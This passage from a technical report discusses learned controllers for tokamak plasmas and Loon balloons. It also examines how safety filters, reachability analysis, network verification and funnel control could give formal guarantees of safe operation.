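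The TCV ramp-down project searched for a safe path between such limits. Its reward deducted points for time, current and stored heat, and for crossing limits on quantities linked to disruptions. The penalty for crossing a hard limit was 50 times that for a soft one. For the Greenwald fraction, the soft limit was 0.8 and the hard limit was 1. The researchers applied these penalties only when more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed a limit, because a plan that avoided every possible violation would probably have been too slow. They programmed the resulting timetable for the plasma's current, shape and heating into TCV's control system by hand.

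The original ramp-down, designed without the algorithm, disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes with 4 kilojoules of heat. The goal was to get down to 40 kiloamperes and 0.5 kilojoules. Halving the current cuts the magnetic energy to about a quarter, so a disruption at the goal would release much less energy than the original one. An early optimised shot reached the goal before disrupting, but it followed its intended shape poorly because of an old software fault. The researchers used two more shots to deal with the fault.

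The next shot ended in a vertical displacement. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall had differed slightly from the plan, which increased the growth rate of the instability tenfold. The researchers added random errors in the gap to the simulation and trained again. A later shot had similar errors without the sharp rise in growth rate, even though its plasma was more elongated, which would normally make it less stable.

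This is a clear example of parameter variation making a controller safer. But the researchers learned which quantity to vary by losing a plasma, which is much riskier on a large tokamak. They suggest that machines such as ITER could use the method while they gradually increase performance. Early failures would then happen at low current, provided that the problems that matter later also appear there.

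The project used nine shots, including the two spent on the software fault. The plasmas ended with significantly less heat than those in five earlier high-performance shots, whether or not the statistical test included the two debugging shots. The reduction in current was significant only when the test excluded them. One of the last shots lost some heating power and developed a tearing mode, neither of which the simulation had included. It still ended successfully, though the researchers describe this as fortunate.

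The simulator was probably more important than the learning algorithm. It could run about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor, which let the team retrain both the model and the plan in under ten hours. The plans were fairly simple, and the researchers acknowledge that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

### Preparing for SPARC

Some of the same researchers had already applied this approach to SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to produce a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions supply much of the heat. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to lower the current while staying within limits linked to disruptions. They trained it on a fast model that combined physics with machine learning, then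 moved it to a more detailed simulator, where it again completed the ramp-down within the limits.

The second simulator was a useful test because the policy could not rely on errors that existed only in the first. However, it could not reveal errors that both simulators shared, and the fast model was trained on simulations of SPARC, not on experiments.

Wang and colleagues argue that, for a machine like this, reinforcement learning should produce a library of ramp-down plans instead of controlling the plasma live. Engineers could check each plan before an experiment, and the control system would select one when it needed to end the plasma. This replaces a large network with a limited list of actions. The control system could still misjudge the plasma's condition and choose the wrong plan, or the library might not contain a suitable one.

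Better simulators could also prepare learned controllers for plasma changes that the TCV training left out. In 2024, DeepMind released TORAX, an open simulator that predicts changes in temperature, density and current in the plasma's interior, partly to help train more advanced controllers. Such a simulator would not by itself protect a machine from a controller's mistakes.

### Magnetic control on other tokamaks

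Several groups have taken up direct magnetic control since the TCV trial. On DIII-D, the 2025 work with raw magnetic signals led to an experiment, which Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues reported in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) cites it as a demonstration of "static" magnetic control. This presumably means holding a fixed configuration, which is easier than controlling the changing shapes on TCV.

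Other projects have addressed parts of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* cites 2026 work on the Chinese tokamak EAST that used reinforcement learning to control the plasma's shape during large, sudden disturbances. Disturbances are a good test for a learned controller because they push the plasma away from the conditions most common in training. Earlier, on the South Korean tokamak KSTAR, Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan control signals for the plasma's pressure, then checked them in experiments.

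Two papers from August 2026 cover EXL-50U, a Chinese spherical tokamak, whose plasma is shaped more like a cored apple than a doughnut. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies a learned controller to the task that leaves the least time to correct a mistake. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) uses a state-space model, a compact set of equations for how the plasma responds to its controls. Such models usually run much faster than a full plasma simulator but are less reliable far from the conditions they were built for.

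Researchers can also train a controller on stored data, a method called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) uses it to control how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. This avoids trial and error on the machine, but the records contain little information about actions that operators have never tried. Degrave and colleagues had a similar concern about TCV, where there were few or no past experiments with the newest plasma shapes.

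Neural networks can also improve magnetic control without replacing the conventional controller. On MAST Upgrade, a British spherical tokamak, researchers have tested networks that quickly calculate "virtual circuits", combinations of coil currents that each change one feature of the plasma's shape and leave the others nearly unchanged. A conventional feedback loop can then set how much of each combination to use. In the FreeGSNKE program, commands from this kind of controller pass through the layer that limits coil currents before they reach the simulated power supplies.

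Researchers have also tested a new neural-network approach to magnetic control on TCV. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* treats magnetic control as a decision problem in which the controller has incomplete information about the plasma, and presents both this approach and deep reinforcement learning as approximate ways to solve it. The TCV experiments produced precise plasma shapes. In simulation, a single network also controlled diverse shapes, whereas the 2022 trial used a separate policy for each kind of experiment. In August 2026 the researchers still listed routine use on TCV as future work.

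## What the two safety arguments share and what a formal guarantee would have required

Neither team could show that its network would always give safe commands, so both safety arguments depend largely on what a bad command could do. The table compares the two arguments as far as the published documents allow.

| | Loon's balloons | TCV's plasmas |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Entering closed airspace, losing power, bursting, or coming down on people or aircraft | Losing the plasma, overloading a coil, or straining the vessel |
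| What limited it | Slow motion, onboard limits on pressure and battery use, other steering controllers, flight engineers and a termination system | Limits learned in training, a conventional controller until handover, short experiments and low stored energy |
| Evidence | Simulation, one comparison over Peru and nearly 3,000 flight hours over the Pacific | Simulation, timing tests and about 100 shots |
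| What remained unproved | That a balloon near closed airspace could always find a wind leading away from it, and that serious failures were rare enough | That a policy would hold its plasma or keep every coil current within its limit |
| Where the documents are silent | What the safety layer blocked, how often it acted, and how many serious events occurred | Which coil protection was active, whether a supervisor or fallback was running, and how many shots disrupted |

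Loon's safety argument depends on catching mistakes before they do harm. On TCV, little could have intervened once a policy began losing control of the plasma, but losing the plasma normally ended only one short experiment. The arguments differ mostly because a plasma changes much faster than a balloon drifts.

### How much time there is to intervene

At a growth rate of 1,400 per second, a small vertical displacement of the plasma grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in 0.71 milliseconds, during which the policy sends seven sets of voltages. A balloon needs 2 to 4 hours to cross its altitude range, and a controller that decides every three minutes makes 40 to 80 decisions in that time. The balloon's crossing takes 10 to 20 million times as long but allows only about 6 to 11 times as many decisions. The two times measure different things, since the plasma's displacement makes it move away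 faster and a balloon's drift has no such effect. Even so, they show that speed is a much bigger problem for people than for software.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* also reports that plasma instabilities grow on a scale of milliseconds. *Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated control task modelled on MAST Upgrade, in which a vertical displacement doubles in about 1.5 milliseconds, against 0.5 milliseconds in TCV's most elongated plasma. The simulated controller is also slower, so it can act only about three times per doubling, compared with five on TCV.

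Nobody could have rescued a plasma by hand, because an uncorrected displacement of one micrometre would reach 10 centimetres in about 8 milliseconds if the growth rate stayed at 1,400 per second. People could intervene only between shots, by deciding not to run a policy again. On Loon, a command and its reply took one to three minutes, so an engineer could spend half an hour on a problem and still have most of a balloon's descent time left. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the balloon would drift 18 kilometres in that time, which matters mainly near a border or a storm.

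Software could switch to a fallback controller on either machine, but on TCV the switch would have to be almost immediate. In the earlier example, a fallback for the most elongated plasma had about eight control steps available. If the monitoring software waits for three readings to rule out noise and the power supplies take two steps to respond, only three steps remain.

The fallback would therefore have to run alongside the policy, with its voltages ready at every step. If it was a conventional controller that adds up past errors, it would keep adding errors it could not correct while the policy was in control, so engineers would have to limit or reset that sum. A balloon loses at most a few minutes when its controller changes, but it may have no useful wind to move to, however much time it has.

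### What a proof has to contain

A formal guarantee requires a model of the machine with a known limit on its error, a set of safe states, and proof that the controlled machine never leaves that set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control theory, calls such a set forward invariant. It notes that a machine can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one later.

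A simplified model of a vertically unstable plasma shows how this happens. Let the plasma's displacement $z$ change at the rate

$$\dot z = \gamma z + v, \qquad |v| \le v_{\max}$$

where $v$ is the speed at which the coils push the plasma. The growth rate $\gamma$ is 1.4 per millisecond, and the coils can push at up to 2.8 centimetres per millisecond, an invented figure. At a displacement of 2 centimetres, the instability carries the plasma outwards at 2.8 centimetres per millisecond, which the coils can only just cancel. If the plasma is closer to the centre, they can bring it back. If it is further out, it escapes even at full power.

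If the wall is 10 centimetres away, a plasma displaced by 3 centimetres has not touched it yet but will hit it about 1.5 milliseconds later whatever the controller does. The safe set is therefore $|z| \le v_{\max}/\gamma$, or 2 centimetres, rather than the full 10.

Uncertainty makes the set smaller. If disturbances missing from the model can push the plasma outwards at up to 0.7 centimetres per millisecond, the coils can hold it only while it is within 1.5 centimetres of its intended position. If commands also take effect one control step late, the controller must act by the time the plasma is 1.2 centimetres out of place, even if the coils do nothing harmful in the meantime. If the estimated position can also be wrong by 1 centimetre, the controller must act when the plasma appears to be only about 2 millimetres out of place.

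All these limits have to be true maximums, because a proof based on an average disturbance or a typical measurement error would not cover the cases in which the plasma is most likely to escape.

### Applying the requirements to TCV and Loon

The simplified plasma has one state variable, whereas a model of TCV must include the currents in 19 coils and the vessel wall, the total plasma current, and some description of how pressure and current vary inside the plasma. The policy reads 92 magnetic and current measurements, none of which directly measures the currents in the wall or the conditions inside the plasma.

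Two plasmas that behave differently can produce nearly the same sensor readings. The policy has no memory, so it would command nearly the same coil voltages for both. A proof would have to show that these voltages are safe for every plasma that fits the readings. Alternatively, engineers could add a program that estimates the parts of the plasma's state that the sensors don't measure, with a proven limit on its error. Degrave and colleagues give an accuracy of 1 centimetre for the reconstructed plasma edge, but this is a typical value and not an upper limit on the error.

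The proof would also need limits on the simulator's errors. The ranges over which training varied the pressure and other quantities would have to cover every plasma the policy might control. The proof would also need a limit on how fast those quantities change when heating begins or a burst occurs at the plasma's edge.

Sensor noise also makes a formal guarantee harder. Degrave and colleagues modelled it with a bell curve, which sets no limit on how large the noise can be. A proof could assume a limit or allow a small chance of failure at each step. At 10,000 steps a second, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step adds up to about a 1% chance for each second of plasma.

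Even a complete proof would cover only what the simulator models. It could show that coil currents and the edge safety factor stay within their limits, but not that the plasma never disrupts, because the simulator leaves out many of the processes that cause disruptions.

A balloon can be described with far fewer state variables than a plasma, and the equations for its motion are simple. The main obstacle to a formal guarantee is the wind. A proof would need a limit on the forecast error, and the average error of 4.5 metres per second could not serve as that limit because the largest errors are much bigger.

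If the limit allows the wind at every height to blow towards closed airspace, a balloon cannot stay safe indefinitely in the air, because even at 10 metres per second it would drift 864 kilometres a day. A proof would have to include landing as a last resort. If the wind never exceeds 30 metres per second and a descent takes 40 minutes, a balloon that starts its descent more than 72 kilometres from a border will land before reaching it. But it would also need a safe place to land, so the proof would have to restrict where the balloon flies long before it approaches the border.

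Loon could have aimed for a probabilistic guarantee instead. Schoellig and colleagues describe how controllers can use uncertainty estimates to keep the chance of breaking a limit low, and Loon's wind program produced such estimates. The calculated chance is correct only if the program's assumptions about the wind and the measurement noise are correct. If the wind estimates at neighbouring heights are wrong together more often than the program assumes, several of a balloon's escape routes could fail at once.

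### Filters that check every command

A safety filter is a safety layer with a mathematical rule for deciding when to change a command. One kind uses a control barrier function, $b(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In a simple version, the filter accepts a command only if the predicted next state satisfies

$$b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha\, b(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

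This allows the machine to use up only a fraction $\alpha$ of its remaining margin in one step.

For the simplified plasma without disturbances or delays, let $b = 2 - |z|$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. At 1.8 centimetres, the remaining margin is 0.2 centimetres, so the next displacement may be at most 1.9 centimetres. Without a push from the coils, the plasma would move to 2.07 centimetres. If the network outputs no push, the filter applies the smallest push that keeps the plasma within 1.9 centimetres, which is a little more than half of full power.

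The guarantee assumes that the filter has the correct state and can correctly predict the next one, or that its rule allows for the largest possible errors in both. It also assumes that an acceptable command exists everywhere in the safe set. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a suitable function is generally hard to find for a nonlinear machine, and that the set it defines is usually smaller than the true safe set.

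Reachability analysis can calculate the largest safe set by starting from states that break a limit and working backwards to rule out every state from which the system cannot avoid reaching them. The usual method divides the state space into a grid, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, six variables give a million combinations, and TCV's 19 coil currents and plasma current alone would give $10^{20}$.

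A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the whole set. At each step it searches for a backup plan that starts with the network's command, stays within every limit and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe. If it finds one, it lets the command through. Otherwise it changes the command as little as possible to make a plan work. The filter needs a good model and a final set that is safe, and it must stay further from the limits to allow for model errors. A related method, shielding, simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan.

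On TCV, such a filter would have had to share 50 microseconds of computing time per step with the network. At the training simulator's speed, checking ten steps ahead would have taken around 20 seconds. A linear model would have been much faster. Degrave and colleagues derived one from the simulator to calculate growth rates after experiments, but its errors would have increased as the plasma changed shape.

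Loon had minutes for each decision and data centres to do the calculation, so the wind was a bigger problem than computing time. Computing time is still generally a problem for fast machines. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes efficient lookahead at scale as an open challenge. It trains a safety filter on examples near the edge of the safe set and demonstrates the filter on human-driven vehicles at the limits of their handling.

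### Verifying the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove that the network's own commands are safe. The usual industrial method is to test many simulated runs, but *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that this cannot give a formal guarantee. A verification program checks whole ranges of inputs instead of individual examples.

Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. The program encloses this bent function between two straight lines, which makes the calculation fast but the resulting range somewhat too wide. If the final range is too wide to be useful, the program splits a unit's inputs into those below zero and those above zero, and calculates each case separately. Each split can double the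 number of cases.

TCV's policy has about 1,000 hidden units with smooth activation functions, so splitting the input range tightens the computed bounds on its output but doesn't make them exact. The policy's size alone might not prevent verification, because programs that check a network in isolation can handle large networks. They could show, for example, that the policy's voltages stay within a certain range for a given range of sensor readings.

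Including the machine is harder because each command changes the state, which changes the next readings and the next command. The program has to enclose all the states that might result, and some of the overestimate at each step carries over to the next. If the enclosure grew by an unnecessary 10% per step, it would be more than 100 times too large after 50 steps. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that combining separate calculations for the network and the machine often makes errors compound rapidly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by also working backwards from the states of interest, but still has to trade precision against scale.

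Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested current programs on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 control steps. Their new program, CLIPPER, completed 10, and the best of the five others completed eight. In four of the problems the requirement was false, so the programs only had to calculate the possible states. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the other eight, all with at most six state variables. No program completed the 12-variable quadrotor problem.

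Fifty control steps would cover 5 milliseconds on TCV or two and a half hours of a balloon flight. One second of plasma control takes 10,000 steps, and a two-day flight takes 960. Engineers could avoid the long calculation by proving that one step from any state in a suitable safe set always ends in that set. They would still need to find such a set and check every state in it.

The difficulty of a problem also depended on more than its size. CLIPPER took half a second for a six-variable system over 50 steps, but more than 14 minutes for a four-variable system over 30 steps. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's difficulty with some systems to motion that rotates the set of possible states, because its rectangular enclosures fit a rotated set poorly. They converted continuous motion into discrete steps, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not directly to a physical machine.

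### A guarantee for part of a tokamak's control

Researchers have proved more about slower parts of tokamak control. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (Berger, 2026) considers a plasma that produces much of its own heat through fusion. The controller adjusts external heating and fuel to keep the plasma's stored energy and electron density close to their targets. The model has five state variables, and Berger illustrates the method with a simulated ITER plasma.

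The method, funnel control, sets a permitted band around each target in advance and reacts more strongly as the error approaches the edge of the band. It requires facts about the system's structure, such as how directly heating and fuelling affect the measured quantities, and assumptions about the disturbances. It does not require an accurate model of the plasma's rate of heat loss, which physicists estimate from past experiments. This is useful for ITER, which Berger says must reach high performance within about 1,200 commissioning discharges, leaving little time for tuning.

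The machine cannot apply negative heating, so the controller may be unable to lower the stored energy fast enough. If that happens, the method temporarily moves the target. Berger proves that the errors, measured from the moved targets, stay within their bands as long as the movements stay below limits chosen in advance. With a band of 5% and a movement of up to 10%, for example, the stored energy could be 15% away from its original target without contradicting the proof. Berger gives conditions under which the movements stay small enough, but engineers would have to check that a real machine meets them.

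The energy in this model changes over about 3.5 seconds, nearly 5,000 times longer than the growth time of TCV's most elongated plasma, so the proof does not solve TCV's problem. However, Berger proposes that a funnel controller could take over when the plasma approaches the edge of its band, which suggests how a learned controller might fit into a proven system.

Other methods, such as conformal prediction, offer statistical assurance. Researchers measure a model's errors on cases kept out of training and use them to set a safety margin. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) applies this to a tokamak task in which the controller has to follow targets for pressure and internal inductance while keeping the safety factor above a limit. The safety factor never fell below the limit in tests, but the margin may be too small if a real plasma behaves differently from the cases used to set it.

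*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter that adjusts the margin as the machine runs. The filter switches to a safer policy when its recent prediction errors suggest that the next action might be unsafe. It reduced violations in simulations of a car and other tasks, including unfamiliar conditions. The paper describes the guarantee as soft, so it would not be enough where a single violation is unacceptable.

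### Does the policy need a proof, or only the layer around it?

Degrave and colleagues propose measuring their controller's robustness in future work, and they cite two methods that address the problem. The first, a 2017 method that Schoellig worked on, builds stability guarantees into the learning process. The second, a 2021 method that her co-authors Andrea Carron and Melanie Zeilinger worked on, uses a predictive safety filter to certify a learned controller's commands.

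The reason to prove only an outer layer safe is that the proof then doesn't depend on the network. Model-free reinforcement learning, which both trials used, has no built-in guarantee, and networks change often. TCV's team trained a new policy for each kind of experiment, and Loon developed a series of them. A proof about the outer layer would hold through such changes as long as the machine and its limits stayed the same, while a proof about one network's commands would not automatically apply to the next network.

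To prove, for example, that Loon's minimum battery charge protects the essential equipment, engineers would need an upper limit on the power it might use before the solar panels start working again. Alexander and colleagues found solar power very predictable. Heating was less predictable, because it depended on the air temperature and on infrared radiation from below. Engineers would therefore have to assume an especially cold night, but they would not need to know anything about the network.

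A similar proof could cover a layer that limits TCV's coil currents, but protecting a coil might mean losing the plasma. That would normally be acceptable on TCV but might not be on a larger tokamak.

The main objection to relying on an outer layer is that it can only choose among the actions available to the machine. It can't steer a balloon away from closed airspace when every reachable wind leads there, or recover a plasma that has moved too far for the coils to bring it back. The layer has to act before the machine reaches such a state, so it must be able to tell accurately which states are recoverable. Identifying those states may be most of the work of proving the policy safe.

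But the objection doesn't show that the policy itself needs a proof, because even a perfectly verified network could not escape from those states. A verified policy and a filter would both have to keep the machine out of them, and a filter that looks far enough ahead could do this for any network. For a balloon, this might mean staying further from borders and spending less time near the target. Even then, because wind forecasts are poor, the filter could probably guarantee only a probability of avoiding those states.

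For a very unstable plasma, the filter may have to intervene so often that the learned policy is rarely in control. In the simplified model with disturbances, delay and measurement error, the filter had to act when the plasma appeared to be 2 millimetres out of place. The policy's average edge error for the most elongated plasma was 1.6 centimetres. Edge error and vertical displacement are different quantities, but the comparison suggests that a filter with such a small margin would override the policy much of the time. The fallback would then need to be a fully capable magnetic controller, and engineers might have little reason to use the learned policy as well.

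A less elongated plasma would make an outer layer much more practical. With the same coils and a growth rate of 150 per second, as in TCV's basic demonstration, the simplified model's recoverable distance increases from 2 centimetres to almost 19, which is beyond the wall. A filter could then let the policy's commands through unchanged most of the time and still have room to recover the plasma. On a machine that cannot tolerate disruptions, engineers could therefore begin with less elongated plasmas and increase the elongation only as far as a proven fallback can still recover the plasma.
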